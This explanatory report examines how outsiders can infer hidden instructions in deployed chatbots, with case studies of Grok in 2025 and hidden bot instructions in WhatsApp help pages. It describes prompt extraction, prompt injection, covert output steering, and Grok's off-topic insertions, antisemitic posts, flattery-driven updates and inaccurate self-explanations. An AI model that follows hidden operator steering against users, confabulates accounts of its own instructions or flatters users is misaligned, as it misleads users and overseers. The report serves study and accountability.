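# Inferring hidden instructions in deployed chatbots from their public behavior

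## What shapes a chatbot's answer and what outsiders can see

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model and the software through which a company offers it to the public. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies also write instructions for their chatbots in ordinary language, covering matters such as tone, forbidden subjects and when to search the web. In most products users never see these instructions, but outsiders have recovered some of them, or inferred that they existed, from the chatbots' public behavior.

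A company can change what millions of people read by editing a paragraph of its chatbot's instructions, so employees, journalists and regulators have reason to ask whether someone has done so for political or private ends. Sometimes the suspicion begins with an insider who describes a secret change but has no document to show. Outsiders can then question the chatbot, but its answers depend on several parts of the system, and the written instructions are only one of them.

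### One question through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot what critics have said about the company's chief executive. The answer depends first on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The model learns from general text, and its developers then adjust it with examples and ratings until it answers the way they want. A tendency stored in the weights, such as softening criticism of the company, is a *trained-in behavior*. It needs no instruction at the time of the conversation.

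Changing the weights takes more work than editing text, but a developer can still do it within days. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter its users, and began to withdraw it on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A change of this kind usually shows only in the answers, but occasionally a model can recite text from its training that is not in its current instructions. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in the instructions it received at run time. Anthropic confirmed using the text in training and later published it, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026) by the programmer Simon Willison.

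The operator puts a *system prompt*, text that tells the model how to behave, in front of the user's question. Developers train models to rank this text above the user's requests. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Nintendo's Mario and Luigi; the model should refuse. Several parties may write parts of the text. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's maker sets rules that nobody downstream can override, a business that builds on the model adds its own, and the user's standing preferences rank last. Each party may be unable to see what the others wrote. If the company in the example licenses its model from another firm, a line about the chief executive could be in either firm's text.

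Operators can edit a system prompt without retraining the model, and they do so often. xAI, the maker of Grok, deleted a line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July 2025 and added a similar one three days later, as Neumann and colleagues show from the company's public record of changes. The flattery episode at OpenAI also involved the prompt. An employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote in late April that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now corrected it. Outsiders had extracted the prompt before and after the correction, so Willison (2025) could compare the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. In its 2 May account, OpenAI attributed the problem to the model update. Both explanations may be right, since a new model can behave badly with an old prompt, but people inside the company gave different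 explanations within the same week.

From here on, a *hidden instruction* means an undisclosed directive in the system prompt or in any other text that the operator adds while the chatbot runs. The definition includes this other text because a published system prompt may not contain everything the operator adds. In September 2026, Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt did not mention (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). The model described rules for the tool and said they came from separate blocks of text that the software appends depending on which features the user has switched on. Models can be wrong about their own input, but this account agrees with Willison's earlier finding that Anthropic leaves its tool descriptions out of the published prompt.

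If the chatbot searches the web or a company's files, the model also reads the documents that the search returns. For the question about the chief executive, these might be news articles. Anyone who can edit such a document, including a stranger, can change the model's input as quickly as they can save a page. An instruction planted in a web page to hijack a chatbot is called a "prompt injection", and because of this risk developers try to train models to give retrieved text the lowest priority.

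Operators have used the same route themselves. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), published in October 2026, describes hidden text in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages. Its author, Dan Saltman, works for Redact, a company that sells privacy tools. Of the 545 pages he read, 80 contained text that a browser never displayed, in 102 blocks, most of them harmless. One block forbade the bot to recommend a data protection authority to people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. Another barred any reference to privacy law once a user brought up lawyers, courts or legal action. A circumstance that must be present before a hidden behavior appears is an *activation condition*. A tester who never met this condition could not have seen the second block take effect.

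WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them. The blocks disappeared from the pages between 15 and 18 October, but copies at the Internet Archive preserve them. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reported that WIRED's journalists checked the copies from 9 October themselves. This evidence establishes the text and its origin about as well as an outsider could hope. Luis Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, asked how long the instructions had been live and who had read them. Only conversations with the bot could show whether it obeyed the instructions.

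Software may also decide which model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that automated checks, or classifiers, run on every request to its Opus 5 models and on everything else the model reads, and that a narrow set of risky requests goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. The company's apps show users when a request has been rerouted. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's promise, made for its Fable 5 model, to notify the user and label the response with the name of the model that answered. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a similar annotation in the data returned to programmers. Even so, professional testers could not readily tell in June 2026 which model they were getting, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Operators choose whether to disclose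 rerouting, so another operator could reroute questions about its chief executive without telling users.

The last layer works on the output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word), and the software picks one. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, sets out how an operator could adjust these probabilities before the pick:

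P_served(w) ∝ P_model(w) × e^(λ·s(w))

Here s(w) is a score for how well the word w suits the operator's aim, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model would describe the chief executive as "controversial" with probability 30% and as "respected" with probability 20%. If the adjustment doubles the weight on "respected" and leaves other words unchanged, rescaling the probabilities raises "respected" to 33% and lowers "controversial" to 25%. Both words still appear, and the adjustment isn't written as text that anyone could extract. A filter that blocks certain words or answers outright is easier to notice because it leaves a refusal or a gap. Camargo presents the subtler method as feasible but offers no evidence that any major provider uses it for political or commercial ends.

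The *deployed system* is what the public uses, which includes the model and its prompts, search tools, routing and filters. Camargo points out that one model can behave differently by region, type of account and date if the surrounding layers differ, and proves that different layers can produce identical answers. A screenshot of a suspicious reply therefore records one deployed system on one day, and it is much weaker evidence without the date, the product and the full conversation.

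### Why operators keep prompts private, and which companies publish

Operators use system prompts because they are cheap and quick. Companies write them to meet safety requirements, legal obligations and product goals, according to RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), and also to avoid embarrassing answers. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, collects reasons for keeping prompts secret, and most of them are defensible. A prompt may contain proprietary work, and a person who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for a way around it. Many operators also instruct the model to refuse requests for the text. The same secrecy would also hide an instruction that the operator had no good reason to give.

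Anthropic has published the prompts of its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* described as a first for any provider. It still does so, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the prompt in English, is dated 9 November 2026. The company also keeps earlier versions online. It does not publish the prompts of Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office tasks, or the feature blocks that Willison asked about.

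xAI is harder to place. It began to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after an incident in May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a company-by-company comparison of November 2025 from a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, credited it with regular releases. By 31 May 2026, however, the latest change in that collection was six months old, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks such projects. In April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major laboratory that published the prompts of its chat products. Nor did xAI's collection always match what was running. In July 2025 the company blamed an incident on a line that Willison could not find anywhere in the published history.

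The same Future of Life Institute comparison found no disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Willison's April 2026 remark suggests that this had not changed for the large American companies. So in late 2026 Anthropic is the only major developer with a current public record, though a partial one, and xAI's record may be out of date. Regulators may come to see more than the public does, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office.

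A fully published system prompt shows what the operator wanted, but the chatbot's answers may still depart from it. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow them.

### What an outsider can collect

Most outsiders have only *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs to the deployed system and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, prompts or logs. Anything else they learn depends on what the company discloses or fails to conceal.

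| Material | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and refusals | How the deployed system behaves on a given date | Any of several layers may be responsible |
| *Reasoning trace*: the text or search log that some chatbots display as a record of how they reached an answer | Which sources the system consulted, and sometimes whose opinion it looked for | The operator decides what to display, and the record may be incomplete |
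| *Prompt extraction*: getting a chatbot to reproduce or paraphrase its own instructions | Possible wording of a hidden instruction | The model may invent text or recite its training |
| Page source | Instructions inside documents that the chatbot retrieves | No evidence that the chatbot obeyed them |
| Published prompts | Official wording, and often the date of a change | Missing blocks; delays in updating |
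| Open weights | How the model behaves without the operator's prompt | The company's hosted service adds layers of its own |
| Company statements | The cause, and occasionally who was responsible | The company has an interest in the story |

Open weights are model weights that anyone can download, such as those released by DeepSeek and Meta. Whoever hosts such a model writes its system prompt, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025, so a downloaded copy doesn't show the prompt used on the developer's own website. Company statements are most credible when they go against the company's interest, as when xAI confirmed instructions behind Grok's conduct in 2025.

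### Four claims in one allegation

Suppose a former employee of the company in the example comes forward and says, "A line was added telling the bot to protect the chief executive." This statement contains four claims, one of which is only implied because the sentence doesn't say who added the line.

The claim about *behavior* is that the chatbot treats the chief executive more gently than comparable people. Black-box access is enough to test this. A tester asks the same question many times, because answers vary between attempts, and compares the results with those from a *matched control*, which is the same question with only the suspected factor changed. Here, the control uses another executive's name. The choice of that executive matters because someone with a quiet record will get gentler answers than someone who has been through three lawsuits, even if nobody has interfered with the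 chatbot.

To establish the *cause*, an investigator has to show that a hidden instruction produces the gentle treatment. The treatment could also come from favorable news coverage in the training data, a trained-in reluctance to criticize the company, or a search tool that ranks the company's press releases first. The best proof would be the prompt itself, with a dated log, and a test in which the behavior stops when someone removes the line. Outsiders can sometimes approximate that test with a *reference copy*, a version of the same model whose instructions they know. Extracted prompt text also helps, particularly if several people obtain the same wording independently. But a line can be in the prompt without having any effect, so even if the employee is right that the line exists, it may not have caused the gentle treatment.

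A chatbot's answers cannot reveal who wrote its instructions, however many are collected. Identifying the author takes edit histories, approvals, messages or testimony, and even an edit history may name only the engineer who typed the line, not the person who asked for it. In the WhatsApp case, the company acknowledged the instructions as its own, but nobody outside the company knows which employee wrote the one about regulators or who approved it.

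An instruction's *purpose* is the claim most easily taken for granted. Suppose the line turns up and reads "do not repeat unproven allegations about living people". It would shield the chief executive, but a cautious lawyer would also recommend it for any chatbot. Saltman saw WhatsApp's instructions as keeping users away from legal remedies, whereas WhatsApp said the same words were there because it did not want a support bot to offer legal advice. Willison had the complete text when he noticed that Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that music publishers were suing it. He doubted that this was a coincidence. He is probably right, but he inferred it from the timing, since the prompt does not give a reason. Whoever wrote an instruction may also not be its *principal*, the person or organization whose interests it serves. A subordinate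 eager to please could have added the line about allegations without the chief executive ever hearing of it.

Evidence against an allegation can likewise address one claim without addressing the others. A company that truthfully denies that its chief executive ordered anything has answered the claim about the author but not the other three. A tester who finds no favoritism in December has learned little about an instruction deleted in November.

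## Grok in February, May and July 2025: instructions the company confirmed

Outsiders who suspect a hidden instruction seldom learn whether they were right. But three times in 2025, xAI, the company that makes Grok and that Elon Musk founded and runs, confirmed that instructions lay behind answers users had found strange or offensive. Grok answers in private chats, but it also replies publicly on X, the social network xAI acquired in March 2025, when someone tags it under a post. Many people could therefore see and compare the same odd replies within hours.

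### February: a line that users could read

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and users soon posted answers that embarrassed its owner. Grok named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and when someone asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Donald Trump first. xAI dealt with the death-penalty answer by adding an instruction not to comment on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

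Grok's answer about misinformation then changed as well. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that users asked Grok for its "thought process" on the question and found this instruction: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was part of Grok's search instructions, so it ruled out some of the evidence before the model composed its answer. A user who read only the answer would have seen neither a refusal nor any sign that sources had been left out.

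Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line on 23 February in posts quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said an employee had made the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Babuschkin also said that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI had removed the line once users pointed it out.

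The evidence for both the behavior and its cause is about as good as the public ever gets. Several users saw the wording, and an executive confirmed it, against the company's interest. Removing the line also seems to have brought the old behavior back. Nolan asked Grok the question for an article published on 24 February, and it answered that Musk does amplify disinformation. This is only one answer, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

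Everything known about the employee who wrote the line comes from Babuschkin. He said that the employee had asked nobody, but he also explained, as The Decoder reported, that a review before a larger update had missed the change. Both statements can be true if reviewers approved a bundle of edits without reading each one, but then at least one other person had the chance to see the line.

The phrase "thought it would help" leaves unclear whom the change was meant to help. The instruction's wording shows who stood to benefit, but an engineer might have wanted to please Musk, to end a week of bad press, or to stop a few hostile articles from determining every answer. Babuschkin denied only that Musk took part.

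Babuschkin also argued that the episode proved the value of keeping prompts open. The Decoder objected that the prompt contained an order never to display it. Babuschkin replied that the order only kept the text from appearing in answers by accident. xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, so users could read the line only because Grok disclosed it.

The behavior returned in April, but no one could find a line in the prompt that explained it. On 13 April The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, and both replied that it was hard to determine, even after the question was rephrased. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI maintained the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment of output probabilities like the one Camargo later described. When someone called for openness about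 such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point", which neither confirms nor denies that xAI used them.

The April evidence is weak because The Decoder reported no count of answers and no matched control, and a routine model update or different search results could have had the same effect. In mid-May AFP, the French news agency, still quoted a recent answer in which Grok leaned toward Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The February line does not prove that an instruction caused the April answers, even though both protected the same two men.

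### May: South Africa under every post

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" to its answers on all sorts of subjects. The term refers to the unfounded claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of an extermination campaign. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often repeated the claim. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, describe a user who asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then turned without transition to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid. Another user asked Grok to explain a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so, then moved on to South Africa.

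To test Grok before xAI fixed the problem, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" The reply opened with the claim of white genocide, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Chatbots normally vary their answers, but these replies made nearly identical points whatever the user had written. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

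Her reasoning explains why off-topic insertion is a good sign of an added instruction. A trained-in opinion about South Africa would normally appear when somebody asks about South Africa, and a slanted search result would appear when the search relates to the subject. If the same material appears in replies about baseball, television and dogs, the most likely source is text the model receives with every message, most obviously the system prompt. CNBC got the same behavior from several accounts, so one user's history or settings could not explain it.

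Off-topic insertions can come from changes inside the model as well as from instructions. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which its researchers had amplified the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in love stories and in advice on how to spend ten dollars, without being instructed to. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that amplifying a representation this way takes far more work than editing a prompt. Two computer scientists interviewed by the news site 404 Media also suspected the prompt, because someone who wanted a very fast change and did not care about side effects would edit it. Grok's fixation began abruptly and ended within hours, and this timing was stronger evidence for a prompt change than the content was.

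xAI confirmed the theory late on Thursday 15 May. In the statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company dated an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt to about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. The change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to make sure that employees could not edit them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had also reversed the change.

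xAI did not quote the added line or name the person who added it, and as far as the public record shows it has done neither since. The prompts it put on GitHub were the restored ones. A purported text does circulate, because Grok gave one to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer warned against relying on it since chatbots invent such things. The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, written by computer scientists, reports a more useful check. Independent researchers placed a line before users' questions that told the model to treat the claims as true and to cite the chant, and they got answers like Grok's. A line of this sort is therefore enough to produce the behavior, though many other wordings might do it too.

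Grok's replies give some reason to doubt that xAI's instruction was so blunt. In the Fortnite answer, Grok said that courts dismiss "white genocide" as a myth, and in the HBO answer it said it was skeptical of both sides. An instruction only to bring up the subject would explain those replies, but so would an instruction to endorse the claim, if the model's training partly counteracted it.

xAI's statement, the abrupt start and the end after the reversal together establish the behavior and its general cause. We can still only guess exactly what Grok had been told. We don't know who wrote the instructions, and we can only infer their purpose from their subject.

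The cause of a reply Grok posted on 15 May is less clear. Grok wrote that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which it ascribed to "mainstream sources". Sixteen members of Congress later wrote to Musk that xAI had blamed this comment on the unauthorized modification, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). But xAI's statement mentions only a response on one political topic, and The Decoder noted that the company had not said whether the two were connected. The approved prompt may also have caused the reply, by itself or in combination with the added line. Two sentences in it, which the Associated Press found on GitHub the same day, told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to "blindly defer" to established authorities or the media. Outsiders could test the approved prompt,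 but they could not test the combination because they did not have the wording of the added line.

### What Grok gave as the reason

During the May incident, many people asked Grok why it was posting about "white genocide". One user got the reply that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). CNBC got a more hedged answer on Wednesday, that it "appears I was instructed", and by Thursday morning got a denial that Grok had been programmed to promote "white genocide" or any similar conspiracy theory. CNBC's article, carried as NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), quotes both answers. The same day, Nolan and Smith published a reply in which Grok apologized and described an explicit direction to accept the genocide narrative as real.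 After xAI's statement, Grok blamed "some rogue employee".

xAI's confirmation makes the answer in AFP's report look well informed, and it may have been. A model can sometimes report what is in its prompt. But it also reads the user's question, which in these cases was often an accusation, and any posts or articles that the search tool has found. CNBC's Wednesday answer drew on this other material. Grok cited posts by X users and news reports about its own behavior, and concluded from them that there had been "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". It added that the instruction probably reflected Musk's influence, given his public statements. Anyone who had read the same posts could have written that. A model that was reading an instruction in its prompt would also have had no reason to mention training data as an alternative.

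Thursday's denial is equally weak evidence. Grok kept no memory of what it had told other users on Wednesday, so if xAI had removed the line by Thursday, nothing in Grok's input would have looked unusual. It could have described Thursday's prompt correctly and still misled CNBC about Wednesday's. The confessions also differ on whether Grok was ordered to address a topic or to accept a claim as true.

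Grok's accounts of itself were also unreliable in July, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Czopek, it described the posts that evening as an error "from an earlier model iteration", but xAI later traced the fault to software outside the model. A day later, Grok denied ever having made antisemitic comments, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*. Grok 4, which xAI released that week, sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the meme.

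An investigator can still use a chatbot's description of its hidden instructions as a lead. The description is stronger evidence when separate users get the same wording in new conversations, as they did in February, and weaker when the chatbot has searched the news before answering.

### July: the published line and the lines xAI blamed

By July, anyone could read Grok's official prompt. Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, the company added two instructions to the public prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated. The news site The Verge reported the change on 7 July.

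On Tuesday 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. It treated a Jewish-sounding surname on a troll account as evidence of a pattern, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it answered Adolf Hitler. It called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the video game Wolfenstein. Some users were goading it by then, but some of its replies came without goading.

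Most observers inferred that the new instruction had caused the outburst. An NPR report, carried as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), traced the behavior to the weekend's update and noted that on Tuesday, 8 July, xAI removed the directive about politically incorrect claims. The company's public record shows the deletion on 9 July. A new instruction had been followed by a matching outburst and a quick deletion, which looked as conclusive as the evidence in February.

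xAI's technical explanation, posted on the night of 11–12 July, blamed different text. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch page, reproduces the whole thread. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot began to attach a set of old instructions to its input. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault. The instructions stayed in place for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM the next day. To find the culprits, its staff ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the text and checked whether the bad answers disappeared. They identified three passages, which Willison (2025) also quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them, and to reply "just like a human" and keep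 the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and repeat any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. Musk had given a less detailed explanation on 9 July, writing that the bot was "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI's account is probably right in the main. The published line had been in place since the weekend, but the outburst came on Tuesday, after the code update. The list of attached instructions also contains the two sentences about skepticism that the Associated Press had copied from GitHub in May, so at least part of the text was as old as xAI claimed, even though Willison could not find the line about giving offense in the published history.

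xAI restored the permission itself within days. The New York Times, in an analysis summarized by The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, dated its return in the version on X to 15 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* noticed the same wording in Grok 4's prompt, beside a new line meant to stop Grok 4 from consulting Musk's views. If the permission alone had been enough to produce praise of Hitler, its return should have done so again, and none of these reports describes a second outburst. The comparison is imperfect, because xAI had changed the model and other instructions in the meantime.

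xAI's account also calls for caution because the company published the conclusions of its ablations but not the results. A company has an interest in blaming old code for behavior that its new, deliberate wording might have caused. xAI did not say whether the published permission had made the behavior worse. On the night of 7 July, Grok apparently had two instructions that encouraged it to offend, one public and one not, and together they may have had a stronger effect than either alone.

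Even readers who had studied the prompt on 7 July could not have foreseen what Grok would post the next day, partly because the published text omitted lines that the code update attached. But the complete text would not have helped much. Two of the three passages that xAI blamed resemble ordinary advice for running a friendly social media account. They did harm only when Grok replied to posts by extremists, where matching the tone meant joining in, and the prompt did not mention that condition.

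The published permission also required claims to be well substantiated, and those in the Hitler posts plainly were not. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. Words like "politically incorrect" may therefore lead a model to produce the sort of text in which people use them, whatever qualification follows. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. xAI predicted the effect no better than its readers did, although it had the whole text. According to its thread, the company normally runs rounds of tests before a release, yet its staff had to find the harmful lines by experiment afterwards.

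The confirmed cause of the July posts therefore differs from the one most outsiders had inferred. xAI named no author, and by its account nobody meant to attach the old lines. The purpose of the published permission is clearer than that of the February or May lines because Musk had complained in public. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing political violence as more frequent and deadly, and he vowed to change it. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

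### Whether individuals acted alone

The claim that a lone employee was responsible rests on Babuschkin's posts in February and xAI's statement in May. The May statement refers to an unauthorized modification and promises to stop employees from making others, but it doesn't identify who made this one. Many reports went further than the statement. The Associated Press wrote that an employee had made the change, and the headline of *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also says xAI blamed an unnamed employee. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* pointed out the omission and guessed that Musk made the change.

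Gizmodo's case against Musk is circumstantial. On 13 May Musk shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road. The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Grok's fixation began the next day. The early hour in California does not rule Musk out, because he was in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon. He had also intervened in similar ways before. Platformer had reported that in 2023 he had engineers change Twitter's algorithm after a post by President Biden drew more views than his own. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof, and that employees who had seen Grok contradict Musk might have acted to please him.

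The clumsiness of the May change fits well with one person acting alone. Testing the new prompt on a few ordinary posts would have revealed the problem, so the person probably worked in haste and without help. But an executive who gave an order over the phone could have produced the same result, and "unauthorized" means only that someone evaded the review. When a journalist asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk, it replied that the boss would not need to sneak around. Grok had no inside information. Its argument is reasonable, but an owner can also ignore a review process more easily than anyone else.

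In February Babuschkin wrote that the system was working as it should, but less than three months later someone got another political instruction past it. One change could plausibly be the work of an unsupervised employee, but a second suggests that xAI either had very weak controls or tolerated such changes. The Times found that the company had adjusted Grok toward conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints, so an employee could reasonably have thought that a change in Musk's favor would be welcome. The Decoder's summary of that analysis also attributes the May change to a staff member acting unilaterally, but it gives no source beyond xAI's own account.

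Edit logs and approval records would settle most of this. The members of Congress asked xAI in their letter of 21 July 2025 whether it had followed its usual process for the 14 May and 4 July updates, and which checks it had introduced after promising them in May. They requested answers by 11 August.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and lost his job in September 2025, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, alleging that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, disregarded Musk's directives, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. In the complaint, Kim cites the "MechaHitler" posts as proof that his warnings were justified and says that he afterwards worked on reassessing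 Grok's political bias, according to Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by the news site TechCrunch.

Kim also testified before the New York City Council in October 2026. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that Kim described the company's development practices and his fear that Grok could help people build bombs and biological weapons. A SpaceX manager at the hearing, asked about Kim's dismissal, said she did not know about it. Kim worked at xAI through all three incidents, but in the reports of his lawsuit and testimony he does not name anyone who wrote or ordered the February or May lines. If his allegations about testing are true, it is more believable that one person could change the prompt unnoticed, but it would have been just as easy for someone to carry out a quiet request from a superior.

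## Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views: deference with no instruction found

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, the day after it had switched off the bot that praised Hitler. By Thursday, users had noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. xAI had confirmed an instruction protecting Musk in February, so another hidden instruction was the obvious suspect. Outsiders looked for one and found nothing.

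### What users saw

Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and AI researcher, asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok went through Musk's posts on X before answering, although the question did not mention him. Of the 64 citations Grok gave, 54 referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*. We can't tell from a single question how often this happened.

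Grok's logs showed searches for Musk's views on abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports tests by AFP. When AFP asked whether we should colonize Mars, Grok read Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main answer. When AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok said that Musk's recent posts did not mention the election, but that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok used Musk's views to judge a candidate even though it had found no statement from him about the race. Musk did not come up in most of AFP's questions.

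### Willison's search for an instruction

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription on 11 July and asking the model Howard's question. On his first attempt, Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", and answered "Israel". Reproducing the behavior on the first attempt suggests that it was common for this question. But for another user who had asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

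Willison then asked Grok for its system prompt, and Grok recited it. Grok was instructed not to mention its guidelines unless the user explicitly asked for them, which suggested to Willison that xAI was not trying to hide them. Grok was also supposed to use sources representing all parties on controversial questions, so searching only Musk's posts went against the prompt. Willison also asked for the search tool's instructions, which is where xAI's employee had put the February line, and found no mention of Musk there or in the system prompt.

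This is good evidence against an instruction in those two places, but it doesn't rule one out. A model may leave something out when it recites its prompt, and in the same week a code update had given the bot on X extra lines that were not in the published prompt.

Willison's next test did not depend on Grok describing its prompt accurately. The user who had reported the contrary run pointed out that the wording of the question mattered, so Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok ran three web searches and two searches on X, then wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side, despite being asked for one word. An instruction to consult Musk on controversial subjects should have affected both questions, since the subject was equally controversial in each. The result suggests that Grok consulted Musk's views when it was asked for its own opinion.

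Willison ran each version only once, and an instruction limited to questions about Grok's opinions would produce the same pattern. AFP's Mars question also fits his result poorly because it did not ask for Grok's opinion. But Musk is such a prominent advocate of Mars colonization that a search on the subject could easily lead to him anyway.

Willison concluded that there was probably no instruction about Musk. His best guess was that the model had information identifying it as "Grok 4 built by xAI" and had learned that Musk owns xAI. When someone asked for its opinion, its reasoning often led it to find out what Musk thought. Willison saw a good chance that xAI had not intended this.

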